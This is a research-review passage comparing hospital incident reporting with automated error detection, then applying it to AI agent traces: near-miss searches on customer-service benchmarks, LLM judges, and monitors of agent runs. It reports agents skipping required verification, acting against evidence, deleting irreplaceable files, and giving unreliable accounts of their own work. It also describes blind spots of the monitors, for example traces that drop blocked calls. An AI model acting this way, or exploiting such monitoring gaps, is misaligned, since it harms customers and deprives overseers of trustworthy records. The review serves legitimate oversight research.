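The team first tried the idea on two units with 78 and 103 nurses, then ran a fuller pilot on a third unit at the same Los Angeles hospital. The nurses liked it, and the steps were workable. But the pilots cannot show whether the programme raises reporting. They had no comparison units, and the team chose units with willing leaders. A reorganisation during the fuller pilot also increased the third unit's full-time nurses from 26 to 59, which alone could change the number of reports. Three months is too short to show whether nurses would keep reporting once the reminders stopped.

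A randomised trial comparing the programme with usual care on 20 nursing units was still under way in June 2025. Without results from such a trial, there is little evidence that hospitals can raise reporting and sustain the increase. Prompting alone may not raise reporting much, since prompted staff in the study by Jha and colleagues still reported only 4% of the known adverse drug events.

The SAFE Loop also differs from most reporting campaigns in that it asks for more reports about one problem for a limited time, so that somebody can investigate them properly. It would succeed if that problem became less common. If the problem leaves a pattern in the log, an automatic search could measure this change more reliably than the reports could.

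### How much counts vary with the unit

If staff reported a constant share of events, a ward with twice as many errors would file about twice as many reports. *Reporting of Adverse Drug Events* (2005) offers a way to check this, because Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis had two reporting systems covering the same wards. Nurses mainly used one and pharmacists used the other. The study covered 22 months and 94,445 admissions.

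| Reports per 1,000 patient days | Nurses' system | Pharmacists' system |
|---|---|---|
| Preventable harm from a drug | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Drug errors that caused no harm | 1.85 | 41.5 |

Pharmacists reported 22 times as many harmless errors as nurses, but only about a sixth as many harmful ones. The two systems had no harmful event in common. These differences arose partly because each profession sees a different stage of the work. Most of the harmful events that pharmacists reported involved errors in transcribing an order, while 30% of those that nurses reported involved errors in giving the drug. Insulin was among the drugs that nurses reported most often, but none of the harmful events that pharmacists reported involved it.

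The differences between wards are more revealing. Suppose that a ward has $E$ errors, that nurses report a share $a$ of them and that pharmacists report a share $b$. Then

$$\frac{\text{pharmacists' reports}}{\text{nurses' reports}} = \frac{bE}{aE} = \frac{b}{a}$$

If each profession reported a steady share of errors, the number of errors would cancel out and the ratio would be the same on a safe ward and a dangerous one. Instead, the ratio ranged from 0 to 157, with a median of 7.8. Some of this spread must come from small numbers and from real differences in the work, since a ward that gives many drugs by infusion will have more errors that only nurses see. But a range this wide makes it very unlikely that either profession's reports reflect the risk on each ward.

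Reports of harmless errors did not predict reports of harm very well either. In the nurses' system, a ward's reported rate of harmless errors accounted for about 27% of the variation in its reported rate of harmful ones. In the pharmacists' system, it accounted for almost none (0.2%). The study attributes much of the variation to individual attitudes and the culture of each ward. It could not compare the reports with record review, so it does not show which wards were the most dangerous. A manager who ranked the wards by their reports might well praise those where staff did not report errors.

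### What defenders of reporting claim for it

Critics see results like these as a reason to doubt incident reporting as a whole. A post on the blog of the Society of Hospital Medicine calls medicine's "unquestioning embrace" of it a wrong lesson from aviation. Aviation's confidential reports go to an independent agency that analyses them, and crashes come to light without a reporting system. Hospitals need a way to detect harm, and reports capture little of it. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, cites a Canadian study in which reports contained 15% of the incidents that record review found, close to HHS OIG's 14%.

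Defenders of voluntary reporting mostly accept these figures but reply that its purpose was never to count incidents. Charles Billings, who ran NASA's aviation reporting system for 20 years, considered counting incidents largely a waste of time, according to *Incident reporting and patient safety*. Macrae (2015) makes the argument most fully in *The problem with incident reporting*, comparing a good report to the discovery of a faulty orange wire in one aircraft, which leads airlines to check every aircraft of that type. One report is enough to prompt those checks, so the share of faulty wires that people report does not matter.

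On this view, a report is meant to start an inquiry. It can be brief and even partly wrong, because the investigation will supply the details. Macrae argues that biased reporting can also help a safety team learn, even though it makes the statistics unreliable. If the team warns staff about a troubling problem, more people will notice and report it, and the team will understand it better.

A report can also include information that a log usually lacks. In HHS OIG's 2012 interviews, administrators at 34 hospitals said they relied on reports mainly because staff who were present could explain the circumstances and what might have contributed to the event. A nurse can also report that two infusion pumps look alike before anyone confuses them. *Reporting of Adverse Drug Events* adds that reports can reveal kinds of event that have never happened before, and predicts that this will matter more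 as bar codes and computerised ordering remove familiar errors.

Macrae also argues that a report, unlike an automated alert, comes from someone who has shown that they care about a problem and want it fixed. If managers involve that person in the investigation, they gain someone who knows the work and has a reason to make the solution succeed.

A hospital can get explanations without waiting for reports, as Adelman's team did by telephoning clinicians after an alert. Many reports also lack the context that their defenders value. Seferian and colleagues cite studies in which only 32% to 65% of reports gave usable information about the conditions behind an event. The argument that reports can identify hazards before anything goes wrong is much harder to answer, because two similar pumps that nobody has yet confused will not trigger an alert.

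Macrae himself criticises how hospitals use reports, arguing that they copied aviation's system for collecting them but left out its investigators. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to England's national health service, and he suggests recording common falls by other means so that reporting can focus on serious or surprising events. Automatic detection could do some of this counting, though a log may contain little evidence of a fall unless a sensor or a nurse records it.

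Replying to Macrae in *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a research group that had analysed more than 50,000 reports from general practice agreed that hospitals should not simply aim for more reports, but saw value in asking particular groups for particular kinds. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, which draws on an analysis of over 60,000 general practice reports, argues that structured reading of the free text can identify what went wrong and how to prevent it. It also concedes, and neither side disputes, that health services collect too much data and do too little with it. Finding patterns in 60,000 reports does not by itself show that patients became safer.

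### Whether monitoring discourages reports

If reports find events that logs miss, adding detection software that made hospital staff report less would leave some of those events undetected. Staff might assume that the software had already recorded an event, just as administrators in the HHS OIG study suspected that some staff assumed a colleague would report it. Staff might also come to see the software as surveillance and become more guarded about their mistakes.

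Monitoring could also encourage reports. US air traffic controllers who know that the radar software will record a loss of separation have a good reason to file a confidential report, because doing so gives them protection from discipline. They have no such added incentive to report problems that the software can't detect, such as a confusing chart or a tired colleague, even though no log can replace those reports.

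The evidence described so far is too weak to decide between these possibilities. Controllers' reports rose sharply while the FAA was introducing automatic detection, so the software did not stop them from reporting. But controllers also gained protection from discipline in those years, and reports might have risen further without the software. At Barnes-Jewish Hospital, pharmacists filed about 20,000 reports of harmless errors while two programs were already checking drug orders. Heavy reporting can therefore coexist with automatic checks, but we don't know what the pharmacists would have reported without the programs. The hospital studies that compared surveillance with reporting counted both over the same months, so they cannot show whether surveillance changed how much staff reported.

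A direct test would introduce log monitoring on randomly chosen wards and compare the reports that staff filed there with those from other wards. The researchers would need to keep a separate count of reports about hazards and other problems the software cannot detect, because a simple total could hide a fall in them. Such a fall would be a serious loss. If staff filed fewer reports of events that the software already finds, the hospital would lose little except their explanations of what happened.

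Protections for reporters could reduce the risk. Macrae recommends that reports go to an independent safety team that answers to the organisation's board. A line manager who receives them directly may filter out bad news or use them to punish staff. US law also protects information that hospitals send to patient safety organisations, which are outside bodies that collect and analyse reports. But these protections make the two methods harder to compare. Maxwell had to leave reports to those organisations out of her figures. Similarly, the FAA's committees could not check confidential reports with the facilities involved.

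The form of protection also matters more once an organisation has detailed logs. The air traffic controllers' protection covers the event itself, so it applies even if radar recorded the same mistake. A promise only to keep the report confidential would protect a nurse much less if her error also appeared in the hospital's audit log, because her manager could discipline her without seeing the report.

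## AI agent traces checked against written rules

A detector can find a broken rule only if the rule is written down. Many experiments on AI agents therefore use simulated customer service, where a written policy states what the agent must check before it changes anything.

τ²-bench is a common test in which an agent serves simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. It grades the agent largely by comparing the company's final database with the correct version, so an agent that skips a required check of a customer's claim can still pass if the claim happens to be true.

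### What a trace contains and what it lacks

A trace in *AgentTrustCI* consists of the tool calls in order, with their parameters and results, and the agent's final answer. Customer-service benchmarks also keep the conversation with the customer. *AgentTrustCI* also recommends recording the versions of the agent, prompt, tools and policy. Without the policy version, a reviewer might judge a call by a rule the company adopted later.

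The format in *AgentTrustCI* does not verify that a trace is complete or authentic, and traces can have several kinds of gap:

- A trace lacks any fact that the agent never looked up. If the agent takes a customer's word for a booking date, the trace contains the claim but not the date.
- A safeguard may delete the attempts it blocks. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, describe a program that checks each state-changing call before it runs. When it blocks a call, it also removes the attempt from the trace.
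- Some of the work happens elsewhere. In the phone-support tasks of τ²-bench, customers change settings on their own phones, using tools that the agent cannot call.
- The final answer may not be the agent's. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that in almost half of the runs in one part of a benchmark, the software running the agents had produced the answer that was scored.

The deleted attempts matter most for finding near-misses, because a call that a safeguard stops is the closest equivalent to the doctor's cancelled order. A search of these traces would miss such calls.

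An agent's own account of its work is a poor substitute for the log. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long policy documents, found that this account was the least reliable part of the trace.

### Turning a policy into a search

Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, developed a way to find runs in which an agent skipped a check but still reached the right result. The researchers, who work at IBM, built it on ToolGuard, an earlier program that turns a written policy into code. The method has five steps:

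1. Before any runs take place, a language model matches each rule in the policy with the state-changing tools it governs, and writes a short program, called a guard, that tests whether a call obeys the rule.
2. After a run, the checker goes through the trace and stops at each state-changing call.
3. It runs the guards for that call with the same details, such as the booking number.
4. When a guard asks for information from the company's records, the checker searches the earlier part of the trace for a lookup that had already supplied it. Any equivalent lookup counts.
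5. If there was no such lookup, the agent acted without the information it needed. If the run still ended with the correct database, the checker records a near-miss.

Suppose an airline gives refunds only for bookings less than 24 hours old or with travel insurance. A customer gives a booking number, says he booked the flight this morning and asks to cancel. The agent cancels immediately. The cancellation guard depends on the booking time, so it requests the reservation's details. The checker searches the trace for that lookup or another that would have given the time, such as a list of all the customer's reservations. It finds only the customer's statement, which does not count as evidence.

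If the customer booked that morning, the database ends up correct and the benchmark records a success, but the checker records a near-miss. The same call would have broken the policy if he had booked the previous week without insurance.

More formally, let $N(c)$ be the set of facts that the guards need for a call $c$, and let $R_n$ be the set of lookups that would supply fact $n$. Then

$$c \text{ is uninformed} \iff \text{for some } n \in N(c), \text{ no lookup in } R_n \text{ comes before } c$$

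A single missing fact is enough. A run counts as a near-miss if it contains an uninformed call and ends in the correct state.

Checking agent traces against written rules can find near-misses that nobody noticed, because the rule specifies what the agent needed to know, whereas the wrong-patient search in hospitals finds only errors that somebody corrected. Rabinovich and colleagues covered only part of the policy, leaving out rules about what an agent may tell customers and when it must ask them to confirm a change.

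### How often agents skipped a check

Rabinovich and colleagues used the 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of τ²-bench. Six models attempted each task four times, for 200 runs per model. Another model played the customer. The near-miss rate is the share of near-misses among runs with a state-changing call. The number of near-misses is calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | Runs with a state-changing call | Near-misses | Near-miss rate | Policy violation rate |
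|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-chat | 98 | 17 | 17.3% | 12.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97 | 14 | 14.4% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85 | 12 | 14.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 116 | 14 | 12.1% | 22.0% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 93 | 8 | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72b | 144 | 12 | 8.4% | 20.7% |

Agents most often skipped a check when changing a customer's flights. The policy allows a change only to a flight with the status "available", and agents often did not look up the status. They also tended to assume that the payment method on the original booking was still valid.

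The researchers added two lookup tools to the benchmark so that agents could get all the information the policy required. One of them, the flight-status lookup, was the one agents skipped most often, so the results depend partly on how the researchers set up the test.

The differences between models are also uncertain. With so few near-misses, the 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 26% for GPT-5-chat and 4% to 16% for GPT-oss-120b. The uncertainty is probably larger than these intervals suggest, because each model attempted the same tasks four times and may have repeated its mistakes.

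Qwen2.5-72b's low near-miss rate is misleading. Only a successful run can be a near-miss under this definition, but the rate's denominator includes failed runs, so an agent can lower its rate by failing more often. Qwen2.5-72b failed 61% of its runs, which left about 78 successes, while the denominator was all 144 runs with a state-changing call. At least 15% of its successful runs were near-misses.

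Rabinovich and colleagues found no clear relation between near-misses and policy violations. GPT-5-chat had the most near-misses and the lowest violation rate. Six models are too few to rule out a relation, and it is unclear whether the violation rates are shares of all runs or only of failed ones. The result is still a reason not to treat a low near-miss rate as evidence that an agent follows the rules. The same skipped check can be a near-miss or a violation depending on whether the customer's claim was true, which the agent does not control.

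All six models are now old by the standards of the field. Several have newer versions, some of which appear in the later studies below.

### How accurate the search was

To test the search, one of the researchers read about 400 runs, 200 each from Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2.5, and labelled the near-misses by hand. Each agent had 14 near-misses, about 7% of its runs. The researchers then compared two ways of using a language model to find an earlier lookup in a trace, having it read the trace itself or having it write a program to search the trace. Each cell gives the result for Claude Sonnet 4's runs, then the result for Kimi K2.5's.

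| Search method | Positive predictive value | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Program written by Claude Sonnet 4 | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Program written by GPT-5.1-Codex | 41%, 35% | 100%, 100% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex reads the trace | 100%, 100% | 71%, 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 reads the trace | 78%, 74% | 78%, 100% |

The program that GPT-5.1-Codex wrote often failed to recognise lookups that the agent had made, so it flagged 17% and 20% of all runs when the true figure was 7%. The measured near-miss rate depended more on which model wrote the search program than on the agent, since the agents' rates ranged only from 4% to 8.5% of all runs.

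The perfect result rests on about 28 near-misses, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 88%. The researchers also chose the best of four methods and reported its accuracy on the same runs, so it might do worse on new ones. Nobody else labelled the runs, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree. Reviewers of hospital records usually agree only moderately on whether care caused harm, although a missing lookup is easier to identify.

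An operator can inspect a search program and correct it before use. But the method also depends on ToolGuard's code, and if that code omits a rule, the search will not find breaches of that rule.

Researchers can also know the true answers by planting the errors themselves. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated support desk, generated 100 correct runs and made 300 faulty ones by changing a single step in each. In 50 of the faulty runs, the agent issued a refund without the required eligibility check. The reply to the customer was identical to the one in the correct run, so a reviewer who read only the reply could not have detected the fault.

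A checker with eight written rules detected all 50 of these and raised no false alarms on the correct runs. But it detected none of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy, because no rule covered that mistake. When told to check each step against the procedure, a model judge (a language model asked to read the trace and decide whether something went wrong) detected both faults every time and raised no false alarms.

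A test on 100 correct runs is too small to show that a detector is ready for use, because the judge's true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6%. Mohammadi calculates that at that rate, if 5% of an operator's runs contained a fault, as few as 55% of the runs the judge flagged might contain one.

### Counting calls instead of runs

*PolicyGuide* applied the near-miss definition to a newer model, GPT 5.4, and to more than one kind of business. For a standard agent with no added safeguard, 25.4% of state-changing calls in airline tasks and 47.6% in retail tasks lacked a required lookup. These figures are not directly comparable with IBM's 8% to 17% because the two studies measured different things.

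IBM's figure is a share of runs, while *PolicyGuide* reports a share of calls. If 90 of 100 successful runs contain one properly checked call each, and the other 10 contain five unchecked calls each, the near-miss rate is 10% of runs but 36% of calls (50 of 140).

*PolicyGuide* also counted only successful runs of tasks that required a database change. IBM's denominator included failed runs, which lowers its rate. The studies also used different models and versions of the airline benchmark, so the figures don't show whether agents became more or less careful between March and August 2026.

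The difference between airline and retail tasks is easier to interpret because one study measured both in the same way. It probably reflects differences in the policies. *PolicyGuide* divided the airline policy into 43 requirements, and a program could check 14 of them from the details of the state-changing call alone, such as the number of passengers on a booking. It could check none of the 28 retail requirements this way. A call to change an order contains mostly identification numbers, so an agent must look up the order's status, the stock and the balance of any gift card, which gives it more opportunities to skip something.

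In the phone-company tasks, the same kind of audit found no near-misses. *PolicyGuide* attributes this to the limits of the test, which could not check whether the agent had confirmed a price with the customer or whether the customer had carried out repairs on the phone in the right order. More than half of the requirements in these tasks depend on the order of steps.

Two authors independently wrote a separate set of checks from the policy and the support manual, then compared their versions. The standard agent reached the right outcome in 79 of 160 runs, but followed the procedure in only 28 of those. These checks found a breach in the other 51, or 65% of successful runs, whereas the lookup test gave a near-miss rate of zero.

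A safeguard can also reduce violations without reducing near-misses. In the airline tasks, an agent with PolicyGuard, unlike the standard agent, refused every request that the policy forbade. But 32.5% of the PolicyGuard agent's calls lacked a required lookup, compared with 25.4% for the standard agent.

These later studies do not independently confirm that the detector is accurate. *PolicyGuide* does not report a hand check of the calls its audit flagged. In IBM's test, a poorly written search program more than doubled the apparent rate, so the flagged calls need to be checked by hand before anyone relies on the 47.6% figure.

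### Which steps agents leave out

Writing rules for a detector takes a lot of work if the policy is a long manual. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work. A language model writes a task and the checks that a trace must pass, such as "the agent must check the inventory before it assigns someone to collect the item". Separately, the model writes a formal description of what the manual allows. A logic solver then searches for a sequence of actions that satisfies only one of the two. If it finds one, the model revises the checks or the description, and the process repeats for up to five rounds.

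The resulting benchmark has 285 tasks in six areas, including airline cabin safety, office purchasing and the three businesses in τ²-bench. Six models attempted each task five times. They failed 10,895 checks in total:

| Reason for the failed check | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A required call was missing | 6,349 | 58% |
| A call that another step had to come before or after was missing | 2,006 | 18% |
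| The agent made a forbidden call | 2,184 | 20% |
| The agent made the right calls in the wrong order | 250 | 2% |
| The agent took none of several acceptable options | 105 | 1% |

About three quarters of the failures were therefore omissions, and most of the commonly missing calls were lookups. In the airline tasks, agents often failed to look up the flight status, as in the IBM study. The table does not give the number of separate mistakes, because a call with the wrong details also counted as missing and a single skipped lookup could fail several checks.

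One retail task asked the agent to swap an item in an order. The largest open model tested, Qwen3.6, made six lookups in each of its five attempts. These showed that the order could no longer be changed, and the model left it alone. Two smaller models looked up only the order and changed it every time. In these runs, too few checks led to a real violation. Anand and colleagues mostly tested small models, and stronger ones may skip fewer steps.

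*LedgerAgent* (2026) found that missed required actions accounted for 70.3% of its agent's failures. Often the agent completed the initial lookups but then gave up or transferred the customer to a human when it met a complication, such as a problem with the payment method.

Agents can also look up the right information and ignore it. According to *HANDBOOK.md*, agents frequently ran a check that a rule required and then acted against the result. IBM's method would pass such a call, because it checks only whether the agent had the information. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* found that in 72% of failed runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

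### Whether a skipped lookup is really a near-miss

Skipping a lookup may be reasonable. A human clerk might believe a regular customer about the date of a booking, especially if little money is involved and checking takes time. The airline's rule also concerns the age of the booking and does not necessarily require the agent to look up the date. If the customer told the truth, the agent gave a refund to someone entitled to it, and it is hard to see what nearly went wrong.

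An agent can also get the information in a way that the rule's author did not foresee. Mohammadi tested a stricter rule that required the lookups in a fixed order. It detected all 50 runs in which the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the policy, a fault that the original eight rules had missed. But it also flagged 27 of 47 runs by a real agent that the original rules had passed. IBM's method avoids some of these false alarms by accepting any equivalent lookup, but it depends on a language model to recognise which lookups are equivalent, and GPT-5.1-Codex's program did this poorly.

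Rabinovich and colleagues reply that an agent that accepts customers' true claims without checking will also accept false ones. They describe a clinic where patients with Gold membership pay less. If a patient mentions in passing that she is a Gold member, nearly all agents charge the lower price without verifying it. The clinic loses nothing if she is telling the truth, but anyone who learns that the agents don't check can get the discount.

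Some evidence supports this reply. *PolicyGuide* tested agents with simulated customers who made false claims to get something the airline's policy forbade. The customers succeeded in 20% of attempts against a standard agent, but in only 8.7% when a safeguard required evidence from the airline's records. The safeguard also guided the agent in other ways, so requiring evidence may explain only part of the improvement.

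The objection is weaker where the policy explicitly requires the check. The retail policy in τ²-bench requires agents to establish a customer's identity from an email address, or from a name and postcode, even if the customer supplies an account number. An agent that skips this step breaks the rule even if the customer is honest.

"Unverified action" would be a more accurate name for what the method detects. To find out which of these actions were dangerous, researchers could repeat the run and change only the detail that the agent didn't check. For example, the customer could still say that he booked this morning while the record shows that he booked last week. If the agent still cancels the booking, its original cancellation was correct only by luck. Rabinovich and colleagues did not report such a test, although it would be much easier to run with a simulated airline than in a hospital.

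### What benchmarks cannot show about deployed agents

The rates in these studies do not predict how often a deployed agent will skip a check. In the version of the airline benchmark that Kang and colleagues used, the policy forbade what the customer wanted in 24 of the 50 tasks. Real customers probably make such requests much less often. They also behave less predictably than a language model playing a customer.

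The IBM method needs a known correct outcome to separate near-misses from violations, which a benchmark provides but a real company doesn't have. A company could run the guard on its own records to check whether the customer was entitled to the refund, but it would need to know what the records contained when the agent acted, because they may have changed since.

The rules in these tests may also be unusually clear. Anand and colleagues generated 703 tasks and kept 285. They discarded tasks if the checks and the formal description still disagreed after five rounds, and found that the disagreements came mainly from ambiguity in the manual. A company can't discard the ambiguous parts of its policy. It also has no written policy for many tasks, so the rules for those would have to come from the agent's instructions or from experience.

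If a company has clear rules, it could use the guards to block improper calls instead of searching for them afterwards. But a mistaken guard stops legitimate work, while a false alarm in a later search takes up a reviewer's time without affecting the customer. Kang and colleagues found that adding ToolGuard to Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced the share of airline tasks it completed correctly in all four attempts from 72% to 58%. ToolGuard is a rival to their own system, so the comparison needs an independent check.

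None of these experiments compared the search with reports from customers or staff, so they cannot show which errors each method would find. No real person lost money or was harmed in them. As with wrong-patient orders, it is uncertain whether unverified actions predict harm.

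## AI agent traces where no rules were written

The airline agents had a policy that listed what to check before a refund. A coding or research agent usually has only a goal, such as fixing a bug, and permission to read, change and run almost anything in its workspace. It can reach that goal in many acceptable ways. *AgentLTL* (2026), a paper on checking agents' procedures, gives an example of an agent that received the same question about code twice and gave the same correct answer, but took different steps each time. A detector that used one run as its standard would have wrongly flagged the other.

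Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and their past versions. The agent finds 14 files that no program in the project uses and deletes them. It runs the project's tests, which pass, and reports that the repository is tidy. Thirteen of the files were leftovers, but one held measurements that a colleague opens by hand every three months, and nobody had told the agent to keep it. That file was too large for the version history, so no other copy exists.

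The deletion is an adverse event, but the trace looks like an ordinary success. Without a written procedure, an operator could try to find such events by recovering rules from the agent's instructions, comparing the run with past runs, having a language model judge the run, or looking for signs that someone corrected a mistake.

### Rules recovered from the agent's instructions

Operators often give an agent rules without writing a full procedure. The system prompt, which is the standing instructions an agent gets before any task, may include a sentence such as "never email a customer without asking". Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, describe AgentPex, a Microsoft tool that turns such sentences into checks:

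1. A language model reads the system prompt and the descriptions of the agent's tools. It extracts rules about what the agent may write, the order of its steps and the values it may pass to each tool.
2. From the user's request, the model predicts a plan and the state in which the task should end.
3. Model judges compare the trace with each set of rules and with the plan, and score each from 0 to 100.
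4. The program averages the scores, but the total cannot exceed the lowest score on the most important sets.

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 customer-service runs from τ²-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect benchmark score in 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%). Many violations were trivial. Of the 723 that AgentPex recorded in this model's runs, 449 were for writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message.

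In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel duplicate bookings, and it cancelled the correct two. AgentPex marked the agent down for telling her that her itinerary "now makes more sense", because the instructions forbid subjective comments. It also marked the agent down for not checking that the cancellations had gone through, which was a step in the plan a language model had predicted for the task.

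Other violations were serious. In seven instances, o4-mini changed a customer's account without first verifying the customer's identity. The three models had similar success rates on the benchmark, from 38% to 41%, which did not reflect this difference.

AgentPex is much weaker at identifying runs that ended badly. Its score for the agent's messages flagged 48% of the failed runs at the chosen threshold. In a randomly chosen pair of one failed and one successful run, the failed run had the lower score 68% of the time (an AUROC of 0.68, where 0.5 is chance). Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the conversation may not reveal a wrong entry in a database.

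People checked 13 of the tool's flags against the traces and confirmed them all. With so small a sample, the true share of wrong flags could still be as high as 25%. They checked only two runs that the tool had passed, which is too few to estimate how many violations it misses.

Checking a run costs about two US cents, so most of the expense would be staff time spent reviewing alerts. Sharma and colleagues warn of alert fatigue if every minor style error appears alongside serious security breaches. A single mistake can also break several overlapping rules and make a run look worse than it was.

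AgentPex extracts only the rules written in the instructions, which is the bigger problem for open-ended work. If the instructions contain no rules, it returns an empty list. The airline's instructions were unusually detailed and yielded 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its steps. Sharma and colleagues did not test coding agents, whose instructions may not cover most of what they do.

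If the developer's system prompt included "ask before you delete data", AgentPex should extract the rule and flag the lost measurements. The agent would have broken no rule if the prompt had none about deletion. The predicted plan would not help much in that case, because a sensible plan for tidying a repository includes deleting unused files.

### Normal behaviour learned from past runs

An operator with thousands of old traces can try to learn from them what normal work looks like. One method is process mining, which companies use to reconstruct how work flows through an office by counting which step follows which in the logs. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) uses it to draw a graph of an agent's workflow. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) tested whether a graph of this kind can predict failure.

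They reduced every message in a trace to a short label, such as "search", "edit" or "run". They then connected two labels if one had directly followed the other in past runs, leaving out most connections that had occurred only once. The resulting maps were small, with between 7 and 43 points across 12 public collections of traces.

The simplest test is to follow a new run along the map and measure the share of its steps that the map allows. This share predicted failure no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50. On average, the maps allowed at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs. An agent has only a few tools, so almost every pair of steps had already occurred in the past runs, which included failures as well as successes.

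A finer measure is how surprising the steps were. If $P(a_t \mid a_{t-1})$ is the share of past occasions on which step $a_t$ followed step $a_{t-1}$, the average surprise over a run of $T$ steps is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 P(a_t \mid a_{t-1})$$

A step that follows half the time adds 1 to the sum, and a step that follows one time in 16 adds 4.

Cho and colleagues trained a classifier on runs with known outcomes, combining measures of surprise with others, such as how often the agent returned to each kind of step and how many errors it encountered there. On new runs, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 for a phone-company support agent and 0.80 for an agent that fixes software bugs.

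These results are much better, but they required a collection of past runs already labelled as successes or failures. *TrajAD* (2026) also relies on labelled examples to train a detector that identifies the faulty step as well as the faulty run. Benchmarks supply such labels through automatic tests. For tidying tasks, someone would have to review many old runs to find out which deletions had caused trouble.

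Cho and colleagues also built a simple monitor that flags an agent while it is still working if it keeps cycling through the same steps. In the software-fixing runs, it caught 95.5% of the failures, and 85.9% of its flags were correct. Flagging every run would have been correct nearly as often, because 84.3% of the runs failed. In 1,000 such runs, the monitor would catch about 805 of the 843 failures and wrongly flag about 132 of the 157 successes (84%). Cho and colleagues report that flagging every run scores slightly higher than their monitor on F1, a measure that combines sensitivity and predictive value (0.914 compared with 0.904).

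In the tidying example, the agent listed files, deleted some and ran the tests, as most tidying runs probably do. The map records only the kind of step, so deleting a leftover looks the same as deleting the only copy of the measurements. A more detailed map could distinguish them, but each detailed step would occur too rarely for the counts to be reliable.

Learning from past runs can also turn a bad habit into the standard. If agents rarely check for a backup before deleting a file, a run that includes the check will look unusual.

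Some detectors instead search for a fixed pattern that is suspicious in almost any work. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, describes one that detects loops by looking for repeated calls with similar content. This needs neither a written procedure nor labelled runs. But an agent that appears to be making no progress may be working correctly. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that warned a shopping agent when the web page had stopped changing. In one task, the warning ended a fruitless search. In another, the agent was correctly choosing product options when the warning led it to leave the page and lose them.

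### Language models as judges

A language model can classify actions by their meaning, so it need not treat all deletions alike. In the tests described earlier, a model used as a judge did very well when it had a procedure to check each step against. Without one, it has to work from a general list of things that can go wrong.

*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in this role on 1,139 simulated runs. Each model, acting as judge, read a run one turn at a time and decided whether to stop the agent. Every run contained a hazard, and the researchers marked the turn when its first sign appeared and the turn when continuing would cause irreversible harm. In one run, the agent learns that some files are tagged as critical, then skips the confirmation step and deletes them in bulk. The judge should stop the agent after the tag appears but before the deletion, and identify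 the type of hazard.

| Judge | Stopped at the right time for the right reason | Stopped before any sign of the hazard | Stopped too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.7% | 31.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.4% | 31.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.8% | 64.3% | 0.0% |
| Average of all 16 | 28.2% | 46.6% | 0.4% |

In most of the remaining cases, the judge stopped the agent in time but named the wrong type of hazard. The judges almost never let a run continue too long, but on average they stopped it too early nearly half the time. Sun and colleagues found that smaller models often reacted to words such as "payment" and "transfer" in harmless operations.

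An early stop resembles a false alarm because it comes before anything in the run points to danger. But all of these runs later became dangerous, so 46.6% isn't a false-alarm rate for ordinary work. A judge that stopped every run would never have missed a hazard in this test. To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues would have needed runs in which nothing went wrong.

GPT-4o may have come first partly because it was agreeing with its own labels, since it was the main annotator of the two turns that define the right time to stop. A second model also labelled the runs, and people who checked the labels agreed with 90.4% of them.

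Ji and colleagues compared the decisions of an automated judge, Sentry, with those of people. Sentry uses a small language model to check an agent's last five rounds of reasoning, action and result for stalled progress and for reasoning that does not match the agent's observations. In 86% of 200 excerpts, annotators agreed with Sentry's decision about whether to intervene. They judged that 97 of its 113 interventions helped.

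Those figures come from an agent that solved only 20% of its software tasks without help. With an agent that rarely failed, a larger share of the judge's alerts would be false. Acting on false alerts can make an agent perform worse. When Ji and colleagues removed the check on whether help was needed, the shopping agent's average score fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 it achieved alone.

Sentry's list of failures would not cover the deletion of the measurements. The agent was making progress, and its reasoning matched what it had seen, since no program used the file. A judge with a list of hazards might flag the deletion because it was irreversible. But the same reason would apply to deleting a large, worthless file, and the developer would soon learn to ignore such flags. In this trace, unlike the run with the critical tag, the judge could guess the file's value only from its name and size.

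### Signs of correction

The wrong-patient search in hospitals needs no written procedure, because the clinician's own correction points to the error. Agent traces can contain similar corrections. An agent may restore a file it has just deleted or write that it made a mistake, a user may interrupt it, or a developer may revert its commit (a saved set of changes). None of the detectors above counts such corrections, so the case for searching for them is mainly an analogy with hospitals.

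There is some indirect evidence that agents recover from their own errors. Ji and colleagues took 200 points at which Sentry had detected a problem, saved the state of the task and let the agent continue without help. The agent recovered in 33.5% of cases, according to Sentry's own check, which agreed with human annotators about 82% of the time. The recovered errors resemble near-misses, and some may have left a visible correction in the trace.

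The analogy is weakest for undone edits. A doctor places an order because she wants it carried out, whereas a coding agent often edits a line to see what happens, runs the tests, then undoes the edit and tries something else. A search for every undone edit would flag a lot of ordinary work.

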